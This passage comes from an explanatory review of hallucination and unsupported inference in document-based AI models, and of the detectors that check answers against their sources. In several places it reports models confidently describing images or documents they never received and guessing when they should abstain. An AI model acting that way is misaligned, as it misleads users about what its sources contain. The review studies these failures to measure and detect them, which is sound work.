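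In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions in different wordings and also collected 100 responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Their average rating was modestly lower, by 0.36 points, for the past tense than for a generic. Both models rated generics as applying more broadly than laypeople did.

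Other research found few problems with scientific summaries. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators compared 223 model-written statements of a paper's contributions with the 50 papers they came from. They rated 91.7% as fully supported, 8.3% as partially supported and none as unsupported. Any overgeneralised claims would probably be among the partially supported statements.

### Telling unsupported reasoning from invented facts

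In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors about causes separately from invented facts. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of medical consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and procedures. Two doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

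The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%. They classed 82 as fabrications, 56 as negations (which mostly contradicted what someone had said), 33 as errors of context and 20 as errors of causality, which is about one in 650 of all sentences.

GPT-4's summaries of everyday conversations contained unsupported inferences far more often than its medical summaries did, even though Ferracane and colleagues used the same version of the model. One likely reason is that they simply asked for a summary, whereas the medical prompts told the model to add nothing that wasn't in the transcript. Doctors may also accept an inference that a linguist would mark as unsupported.

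One of the medical prompts included an instruction not to relate causes to conditions unless the physician had done so. The instruction's effect is unclear, because a later prompt without it produced fewer serious hallucinations (one instead of four) but also differed in several other ways.

It is useful to count invented facts and invented causal links separately because they need different checks. A reviewer can catch an invented medicine by searching the transcript and finding no mention of it. When only the causal link is invented, the search finds both the cause and the effect, and the reviewer has to check whether the transcript connects them. Some classifications don't separate the two errors. *GRACE* (2026), a test of step-by-step reasoning, puts "an inference beyond the evidence" in the same class as fabrication, while *LongNovel* (2026), a test of summaries of novels, gives causal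 errors their own class. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) argues that evaluators should score the quality of legal reasoning separately from hallucination.

### What a competent reader would infer

Most people who read Greg and Betsy's conversation would also conclude that Johnny is their son. Calling this an error seems odd, because a reader who missed it would have understood less. Ferracane and colleagues agree that such inferences can be reasonable in everyday conversation.

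People accept most of the inferences that models draw. *SocialNLI* (Deo, Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) asked people to rate 1,400 model-written inferences about scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, all involving sarcasm or irony, on a scale from "0% true" to "100% true". The average rating was 86%.

But the models were poor at distinguishing strong inferences from weak ones. Each model wrote arguments for and against an inference and rated both, and a formula combined the ratings into a score. These scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.15 for GPT-4o, the best of six models, and negatively for two others. These are older models, and most human ratings were close together, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. Still, a model can't be relied on to leave out weak inferences if it can't identify them.

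Competent readers leave out some of the inferences they could make. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* could presumably have drawn the same broad conclusions as the models, yet their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. They may be unusually careful because they write for other doctors, and a press office might do worse, but a document-based assistant in a clinic or a law firm should be compared with careful writers.

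Small risks also add up across the claims in an answer. If an answer contains three independent inferences, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 27%. If the assistant doesn't mark its inferences, the user can't tell which statements to check.

*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, offers a workable test for inferences. An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently make it from the transcript alone. It is questionable if other interpretations are also plausible. In Abridge's example of a reasonable inference, a note mentions diabetes after a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar.

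Even that inference could be wrong, because doctors also prescribe metformin to people with prediabetes and monitor their HbA1c. A false record of diabetes can have consequences, such as the London man's unnecessary eye screening. Abridge therefore rates the severity of an unsupported claim separately from its support. Similarly, adding "their son" to a summary of a family chat is harmless, but in a custody case it could be a serious mistake.

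Inferences help most when the user has asked for an interpretation or when the text is hard to follow without one. They are less risky when the user can easily check them. They do the most harm when someone will act on the answer without seeing the source, especially if the answer assigns blame, names a diagnosis or states what the law allows.

### Marking an inference as an inference

An assistant should mark an inference by first reporting what the document contains, then giving its own reading in a separate clause, with the evidence and any serious alternative. A general warning such as "this summary may contain errors" applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't show readers which ones are inferences.

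| Unmarked | Marked |
|---|---|
| Two clinics want to leave because the form slows nurses down. | Two clinics have asked to leave. The memo gives no reason, but Dr Lee's complaint about the form may be part of it. |
| Every healthy choice lowers the risk of diabetes. | Healthy factors were associated with a lower risk. That could mean they reduce it, but an association alone doesn't establish this. |
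| Their son Johnny needs collecting. | Johnny, apparently their son, needs collecting. |

The wording has to make clear whose inference it is. "The study suggests" attributes a conclusion to the study, so it is wrong for one that only the assistant has drawn. "This may mean" or "one possible reading is" would be more honest. Peters and Chin-Yee found that overgeneralised summaries often contained hedges such as "suggests" and "may". In one example, LLaMA wrote that a study "suggests" one drug is more effective than another at preventing blood clots after joint replacement, without mentioning that the result covered only the first 90 days.

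"The study suggests" is a good choice when the conclusion does appear in the study. Peters and colleagues asked people how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was more confident and easier for non-experts. Developers may therefore have to ask for the more cautious wording.

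Some guesses aren't worth including, even when they are marked as guesses. Ramnath and colleagues give the example of a summary in which someone asks for a steak recipe, "probably because they were hungry". The word "probably" correctly marks the reason as a guess, but the researchers still count it as an error, and the summary would be better without it.

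## Why models say more than their documents do

An assistant adds unsupported text when that text is more probable than a supported sentence or a statement that the document doesn't contain the answer. Several causes can raise its probability, and more than one can affect the same answer. These causes add to the difficulties specific to people and dates, such as an author whose gender isn't given or a date with no year.

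### Facts remembered from training

A model's training and its source document can point to different answers, as with the museum leaflet that misprints 1066 as 1065.

Researchers create such conflicts deliberately. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. They ask the model a question without documents and record its answer.
2. They prepare a passage that supports a different answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, describe two methods from earlier research by Xie and colleagues. One replaces a name in a passage with a wrong one, and the other has a language model write a new passage in support of the wrong name.
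3. They ask the question again, this time with the passage.
4. They count how many answers match the first answer and how many match the passage.

A simple score is

share from memory = answers that match memory / (answers that match memory + answers that match the passage)

Suppose 70 out of 100 answers match the passage, 20 match the model's first answer and 10 match neither. Excluding the 10 that match neither, the share from memory is 20/90, or 22%. A document-based assistant should score 0 because its job is to report what the passage contains, even though every passage in the test is false.

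The result depends heavily on how the researchers prepared the passage. If they swapped only a name, other details can still fit the original person, and a model that keeps its first answer may be responding to that inconsistency. A passage written from scratch avoids this inconsistency, but its case for the wrong answer may be more forceful than a real document's would be.

These experiments also cover only facts that the model has learned. No training text describes Rahman's trial of an intake form, so the model has no remembered answer to it. Instead, the memo competes with general expectations, such as that the sender of a memo about a trial usually runs it. Swapping names in passages about famous people doesn't measure the effect of those expectations.

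### Tracing an answer to its context

Another way to study the competition is to measure how much an answer depends on each sentence of the document. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) let a model answer with the whole context, then remove one sentence and recalculate the probability of each token in the same answer. If the probabilities hardly change, that sentence had little influence.

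They measure the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). P is the set of next-token probabilities with the full context, Q is the set without the sentence, and M is the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) is the sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / M(x)) over all possible tokens x. The JSD is 0 bits if P and Q are identical and 1 bit if they have no possible token in common. A sentence's score is the sum of the JSDs for all the tokens in the answer, and the answer depends most on the sentence with the highest score.

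In one example, a model was asked how many wings a mosquito has. The context mentioned "a pair of wings", and the model answered "A mosquito has two wings." The token "two" contributed the most to the score. If the probability of "two" were 90% with the sentence in the context and 50% without it, and "four" took the rest, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for that token would be about 0.15 bits.

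Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,440 questions with four small open models. They measured how often the top-scoring sentence was the one the dataset marked as containing the evidence. Accuracy was about 10.7% higher on average than with earlier methods.

When every sentence scores very low, Li and colleagues conclude that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. They suggest a "low-evidence" warning if no sentence reaches 0.02 bits. But a low score has other possible explanations. If a contract gives its deadline in two places, both sentences may score low because removing either one leaves the other. And if the leaflet correctly gives 1066, the model would produce that date with or without it, so the sentence may score low even though the leaflet fully supports the answer.

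Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, acknowledges both problems. Removing text also shortens the input and shifts the position of everything after it, which can itself change the probabilities. Bouke adds a comparison between the full context and no context, which deals with the repeated deadline but not the remembered date. The signal was weakest on short factual questions that a model can answer from memory.

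A high score can also mislead, because the divergence measures influence, and a sentence can influence a claim without supporting it. For example, the claim "the form slows nurses down" would depend strongly on the memo's sentence about Dr Lee, even though the claim leaves out the attribution.

Li and colleagues also tried to change the behaviour of Qwen2 7B, which contradicted the correct answer in 13.4% of cases even though the context contained it. They weakened some of the internal components that depended most on the context, at the points where those components pushed the output away from the correct answer. The rate fell to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they weakened randomly chosen components. The experiment is hard to interpret because the paper describes the sample as 200 questions that the model had failed to answer truthfully, which doesn't fit an error rate of 13.4%. In addition,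 none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam. Most tests of models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being correct, the expected scores are

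guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

When abstaining earns no credit, any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Even a random guess at somebody's birthday is right about once in 365 times. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a fair answer with some invented content.

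Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of one of them, Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty is t / (1 − t), and the expected score of a guess becomes

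p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

A guess's expected score is positive only if p, its chance of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is worthwhile.

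OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule can matter. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Claude, quotes the figures for two small models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, 1 point off for a wrong answer |
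|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

Without a penalty, the model that almost never abstains ranks slightly higher, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

This shows that common tests reward guessing, but not that they cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove what a test-taker should do to maximise its score. To show the effect on a model, researchers would have to train two copies, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare how often they guess. Developers may also train models on rewards that differ from the public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) does accept part of the argument, attributing some overconfidence in reasoning models to the pursuit of high rewards in training.

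Human preferences may matter as much as benchmarks. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. It also describes a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid errors on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid inventing anything by answering a fixed list of questions correctly and responding "I don't know" to everything else, though few people would find such a program useful.

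The exam argument also applies to assistants with documents, because a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards a guess when a search fails to find the answer. But the argument explains answers to questions better than it explains summaries. If a summary calls Rahman "Mr Rahman", the "Mr" would earn no points in an exam, because nobody asked whether Rahman was a man. A preference for smooth, complete prose is a more plausible cause of such additions, but running the exam experiment wouldn't test this.

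### Documents that don't contain the answer

A user may ask about something the documents never mention, or the search may miss the passage that mentions it. Joren and colleagues wanted to separate these cases from ones where the model had the information it needed and still answered incorrectly. They call a context sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question.

For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Similarly, the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born.

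A context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. The leaflet with the misprint is sufficient for a question about the date of the battle because it supports an answer, 1065. A checker can therefore judge whether the context is sufficient without knowing the correct answer or seeing what the assistant wrote.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 deliberately difficult questions by hand and found that 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. Five models answered the questions, and another model graded each response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

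| Model | Abstained, insufficient context | Correct, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Wrong, sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

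When the context was insufficient, the models still answered between 27% and 50% of the time. Even their correct answers were ungrounded, because they went beyond the documents. All five models also got some questions wrong when the context was sufficient (last column), so better retrieval wouldn't remove every error.

With only 52 insufficient cases, each one changes a model's result by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The models also date from 2024.

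For larger tests, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify each context as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions. It classified the context as insufficient for 55% of the questions in MuSiQue, a widely used collection, although MuSiQue's creators supply the passages and intend every question to be answerable.

The leading models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Memory explains much of this but not all, because some correct answers remained after the researchers removed questions the models could answer without documents. A model can also guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, or use the passage to fill a gap in what it remembers. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passage described the title as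 a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, so the model had to infer that the game was part of the Mickey Mouse series. A checker who allows common knowledge might well call that context sufficient.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when they were given documents. Abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident.

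These figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. Gemini's 100% comes from a set of questions about current events, and 77% of those questions came with sufficient context, so most of the extra answers could be what a user would want. A fairer test would use only the questions with insufficient context and ask each one with and without its passages.

### Documents that never arrived

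Sometimes the assistant has no document at all. A scanned contract may have no readable text, or a link may lead to a login page. If the software forwards the user's request without an error message, the model receives only the request, such as "Summarise the attached contract".

OpenAI tested a similar situation by removing every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

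The improvement did not continue in later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often two successors gave deceptive responses. In the image test, a response counted as deceptive if the model attempted an answer. The report separates questions that demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
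|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Web browser that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's result partly to the integer-only format. A model that may output only an integer can't report that the image is missing without breaking the instruction. But the format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 also did worse on the lenient questions. The format must have interacted with some other change between the two models.

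The browser test more closely resembles what happens when a document fails to load. The model received an error message each time, and the failure rate was much lower. An explicit error may help a model report the problem, but the two tests used different questions, so other differences could also explain the gap.

Researchers who work on images call such an answer a mirage. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for mirages by asking each question twice, once with the image x and once without it:

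with the image: M(x, q)

without the image: M(∅, q)

One test compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. If the model describes image details in both answers, it may not have used the image when it had it. The comparison can't prove this, because a model may read a chart correctly and also be able to guess what it contains.

Readers have little chance of noticing when a model describes an image it was never given. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), these descriptions showed no noticeable differences from those the models wrote with an image. The models rarely mentioned that they were relying on background knowledge or hints in the question. Instead, they described an image that would justify their answer.

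*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes such answers to training data that contain no examples with a missing image, so training never determines what the model should do without one. On this account, the model answers as if it had the image that the question makes most likely. Questions often contain strong hints. For 46% of those in the study, at least one of five models found the correct answer without the image. Any single model's score would be lower, because the 46% includes questions that only one of the five got right. Still, the figure shows how a model could do well on many training questions while ignoring the image.

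The same explanation could apply to text. Even with nothing attached, a request to summarise "the attached tenancy agreement" suggests a landlord, a tenant, a rent and a notice period. Hetzscholdt's essay argues that assistants do write such summaries, but it cites OpenAI's image test as support. Models may fail at a different rate when text is missing, particularly if developers have trained them to notice an empty attachment.

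### Long inputs, long answers and extended reasoning

Adding text to the input might make a model lose or confuse the relevant part. Seekr's test with US Treasury statements was controlled, but it can't separate the effect of extra length from the effect of similar wording.

Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma did better on one collection, HotpotQA, because its passages were shorter. This evidence is only correlational. HotpotQA also has more questions that models can answer without any passages, which would raise the score regardless of passage length. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could keep the question and the relevant passage fixed and vary the amount of unrelated text around the passage.

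Longer answers contain more errors partly because they make more claims. This would happen even if length had no effect on the quality of each claim. Asking for a longer answer does additional harm only if the share of unsupported claims also rises.

Rahman's memo contains about half a dozen facts, so an assistant that has to turn it into 500 words would soon run out of them. It could then repeat itself or start explaining the trial's purpose and the clinics' motives.

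OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on medical conversations. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters, 24% more than GPT-5.2's 2,676, and it was worse at asking for information that might be missing. Its overall score was almost the same, at 62.6% compared with 63.3%. This is only weak evidence that longer answers contain more invented facts, because the models differ in more than answer length and asking fewer questions isn't the same as inventing facts. A better experiment would ask one model to summarize the same documents in 50, 200 and 500 words, then compare the share of unsupported claims.

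Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can help or hurt. They help when the model can work out the answer from its input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison shows that reasoning helps only if the two models had similar training data.

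When the input doesn't contain the answer, a model can use the extra reasoning steps to build on a guess. The models in *MIRAGE* described nonexistent images in their reasoning, then used those descriptions to justify their answers. A document-based assistant might likewise reason from an assumed role for Rahman to an assumed motive. In OpenAI's image test, however, o3 and GPT-5 both reasoned before answering, and o3 failed 86.7% of the time while GPT-5 failed 9%. Other differences between the models must explain that gap, so comparing one reasoning model with another can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Isolating it would require testing the same model on the same questions and documents, with reasoning switched on and then off.

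## Checking an answer against its documents

A program can check an answer much as a careful reader would, by taking one statement at a time and looking for support in the source documents. The usual procedure has five steps, although many detectors skip some of them:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Find the passages relevant to it.
4. Decide whether those passages support it, contradict it or do neither.
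5. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

*Deepchecks* (2026) describes a commercial product that works in a similar way. The product scores every factual statement against the chunks most relevant to it, then combines the scores into one.

### The five steps applied to the memo

The faulty summary of Rahman's memo has three sentences. A good split turns them into eight claims.

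| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Relevant words in the memo | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. Rahman is a man. | "A. Rahman" | Unsupported |
| A. Rahman runs the trial of the new intake form. | "A. Rahman" | Unsupported |
| A. Rahman is disappointed with the trial. | None | Unsupported |
| The trial will end on 11 December 2026. | "Thursday 12 March 2026", "ends next Friday" | Contradicted |
| The trial will end because the form slows nurses down. | "ends next Friday", "Dr Lee says the form slows the nurses down" | Unsupported |
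| The form slows nurses down. | "Dr Lee says the form slows the nurses down" | Unsupported |
| Most of the five clinics are unhappy. | "Two of the five clinics have asked to leave it" | Unsupported |
| The final reports were due on 4 March 2026. | "Final reports are due 03/04/2026" | Contradicted, if "are due" rules out a past date |

A program could easily produce fewer claims than this. "Mr" is a title rather than a statement, so a splitter may drop it, leaving Rahman's gender unchecked. The splitter may also lose the word "because". Amazon's RefChecker, described in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024), breaks an answer into triplets such as (form, slows, nurses). A causal link between two triplets needs its own triplet, and if the splitter leaves it out, the detector checks the cause and the effect but not the connection between them.

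Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, instruct their splitter to keep negations, quantities, time expressions and words that show how certain a statement is. They also give the splitter only the answer, so that it can't adjust the claims to fit the documents.

Rewriting can add a claim that the assistant never made. If "Reports were due on 4 March" becomes "The clinics' reports were due on 4 March", the detector may flag the answer for saying who had to write them. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested rewriting on seven collections of claims, where GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims. The average accuracy of eight checkers stayed the same or fell by up to 1.4 percentage points. The paper still recommends rewriting for searches, since a search for "it will end" is unlikely to find the right passage.

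For the claim about 11 December, a search could return "The trial of the new intake form ends next Friday" without the line that dates the memo. A checker might then count from the day the question was asked, as the assistant did, and approve the wrong date.

A checker can have the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, it might accept the statement "the form slows nurses down" and miss that the passage attributes this claim to Dr Lee.

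Combining the verdicts can hide an error that the earlier steps found. Kamelhar's system sends an answer out unchanged if its grounding score is 0.80 or more, rewrites it if the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, and investigates again if the score is below 0.65. An answer with four supported claims and one unsupported claim of equal weight scores exactly 0.80, so it goes out with the error. *MiniCheck* accepts a sentence if any one of several documents supports it. If the folder also held an old memo about a trial that ended on 11 December, the wrong date could pass.

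Splitting sentences into separate facts also costs money, and it doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, sentences typically contained two to four facts, so splitting multiplied the cost by about that much. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of the paper's own best model by 1.4 points. One possible reason is that a sentence fails if any of its facts fails, so each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

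### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim and returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither (usually called "neutral"). Researchers train these models on large collections of sentence pairs that people have written and labelled. The models are small and take little compute to run.

They work best on short pairs, so a detector has to combine many results. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* describes a version called ContextNLI, which compares every sentence in the answer with every sentence in the source:

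hallucination score = max over answer sentences a (min over source sentences s (P(contradiction | s, a)))

For each answer sentence, the method takes the lowest probability of contradiction across all source sentences. The answer's score is the highest of these values.

Applied literally, this rule would miss most of the errors in the memo. "The trial will end on 11 December" may contradict the sentence about next Friday, but it is unrelated to Dr Lee's complaint. The probability that it contradicts the complaint is close to 0, so the minimum is too. Unsupported additions such as "Rahman is disappointed" would also score low, because no sentence contradicts them. A detector for ungrounded text therefore has to check whether anything supports a claim.

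Answers are also harder to check when the evidence is spread over several sentences. In an interview about airlines, used as an example in *MiniCheck*, one speaker reports that airlines call weather and labour problems uncontrollable. Another replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A summary states that airlines consider both beyond their control "but experts disagree". A checker has to combine the two speakers' remarks to see that the second speaker disagrees only about labour.

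### MiniCheck and HHEM

MiniCheck was trained on data designed to address that weakness. Like an entailment classifier, it takes a document and a sentence, but it returns a single score. A threshold of 0.5 separates "supported" from "unsupported", so the model doesn't distinguish claims the document contradicts from claims it merely fails to support.

Their first method starts with a claim that a person wrote:

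1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences missing. After a check, these become examples of documents that don't support the claim.

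In Rahman's memo, "ends next Friday" and "Thursday 12 March 2026" together support an end date in March 2026, but neither is enough alone. Because the same claim appears with some documents that support it and others that don't, the model can't learn to judge the claim by its wording.

The second method starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, and the program removes the section's sentences one at a time to find out which facts in the summary are no longer supported. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset.

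*MiniCheck* compared the result with other checkers on about 13,000 claims from ten collections, all with human labels.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed, an entailment model | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| FT5-ANLI-L, an entailment model | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore, an earlier trained checker | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
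| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 as a model judge | Not public | None for this task | 75.3% | $107 |

FT5-ANLI-L and MiniCheck-FT5 start from the same underlying model, so the 13-point gap between them comes mostly from the training data. MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost, though the prices and GPT-4 date from 2024.

MiniCheck's output doesn't include reasons or show which words are wrong. It counts a sentence as supported only if a single document supports it, so it may reject a correct statement that combines information from two documents. It was trained only on English.

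HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is the classifier behind Vectara's ranking of models. It takes a source and either a whole summary or a single claim, and returns a score from 0 to 1. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report that the open version, HHEM-2.1, has only 110 million parameters. Vectara keeps most details of its training confidential.

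A single score for a whole summary can hide a small error. On FaithBench, the collection of deliberately difficult summaries, HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 52.6% when it scored whole summaries and 66.7% when it scored separate claims. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM, because FaithBench uses articles chosen because detectors, including HHEM, had disagreed on them.

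### RAGTruth

HHEM's training data included RAGTruth, which is also the most common test set for detectors of this kind. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave six models 2,965 tasks, which produced 17,790 answers. The tasks were of three types:

- answering an everyday question from three retrieved passages
- describing a restaurant or bar from a structured record and customer reviews
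- summarising a news article

Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the exact words in each answer that the source didn't support. Two people labelled every answer independently, and a third review settled large differences. The two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error 91.8% of the time, and on the error's location 78.8% of the time.

Niu and colleagues found errors in 43% of the answers overall and in 69% of the business descriptions. Some of these count as errors because of the labeling rules the researchers chose. When a record had an empty field, such as one for outdoor seating, models often wrote that the business had none, and the researchers counted this as an error. They also counted true information that was missing from the source, but tagged it so that others could apply a looser standard.

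RAGTruth sorts errors into evident conflicts, subtle conflicts, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. The last type is the closest to speculation because it covers "inferred details, insights, or sentiments".

All six models date from 2023, and four of them are small by current standards, but researchers still use the set. For example, *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in September 2026, tests its detector on it.

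### LettuceDetect

RAGTruth's word-level labels make it possible to train a detector that marks individual words. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, built one on ModernBERT, a model that reads text in both directions instead of generating it. LettuceDetect works in three steps:

1. It joins the documents, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. For each token in the answer, it calculates the probability that the documents don't support it.
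3. It joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans and highlights them.

The model learns to predict a label of 0 or 1 for each token in the answer, but not for tokens in the question or the documents. The larger version has 396 million parameters and can check 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor.

Results for such detectors usually come as precision, recall and a combination of the two called F1:

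precision = faulty answers flagged / all answers flagged

recall = faulty answers flagged / all faulty answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On RAGTruth's original labels, LettuceDetect had a precision of 80%, a recall of 78% and an F1 of 79%. Its recall was much higher on business descriptions (87%) than on news summaries (56%). Its F1 for finding the exact words was lower, at 59% overall.

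Marking tokens avoids some problems of splitting. A token classifier can highlight "Mr" or "because" without first turning the word into a claim. But it doesn't show which part of the document conflicts with the highlighted words, and it has no obvious place to mark an omission, such as the missing "Dr Lee says".

A token classifier can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of documents. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) tested LettuceDetect on answers about program code. It reached an F1 of only 0.17 for locating the errors, and the best of the untrained model judges reached 0.22. A new version reached 0.60 after training on a wider range of material that also included Wikipedia pages, research papers and software tool output.

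The researchers had language models insert small errors into correct answers to create the new training data. This gives the exact position of each error without human labelling, but Niu and colleagues point out that artificial errors in general can differ substantially from those that models make naturally.

### Model judges and FaithJudge

A model judge receives the documents, the answer and instructions that specify what to return, such as a verdict, a score, the unsupported words or an explanation. It needs no special training, but developers can train it for the task. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B, a fairly small model, on RAGTruth and got an F1 of 79%, compared with 63% for GPT-4-turbo with only written instructions.

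As a judge, GPT-4-turbo flagged 98% of the faulty answers, but fewer than half of its flags were correct according to the original labels. Other judges tend to miss faulty answers instead. A judge's verdicts depend on the model and its instructions, including how much inference the instructions allow.

Tamber and colleagues tested several judges on four collections. GPT-4o had the best average balanced accuracy, at 77%. The strongest judges did slightly better when they read a whole summary than when they received a list of claims, but the prompts also differed. Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, did much better with the list, averaging 68%, compared with 58% or 59% with the whole summary. A long summary may be too much for a weak judge to check at once.

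The FaithJudge method gives the judge other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people marked in them. Each annotation includes the faulty words, the relevant part of the source and a label such as "unwanted" or "benign". If one of those summaries confused two people in the article, the judge can check the new summary for the same mistake.

OpenAI's o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench when given nine annotated summaries of each article, a method called FaithJudge. Without them, its best result was 69%. FaithJudge still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors, about one in five, and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 that were fully consistent. It was weaker on summaries whose only additions were benign and supported by world knowledge, passing 50 of 84. The balanced accuracy excludes these less clear cases.

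To judge a summary, FaithJudge needs human annotations of other summaries of the same document. This method suits a ranking in which every model summarises the same articles. An assistant can't use it on a user's new memo, because nobody has annotated summaries of that memo.

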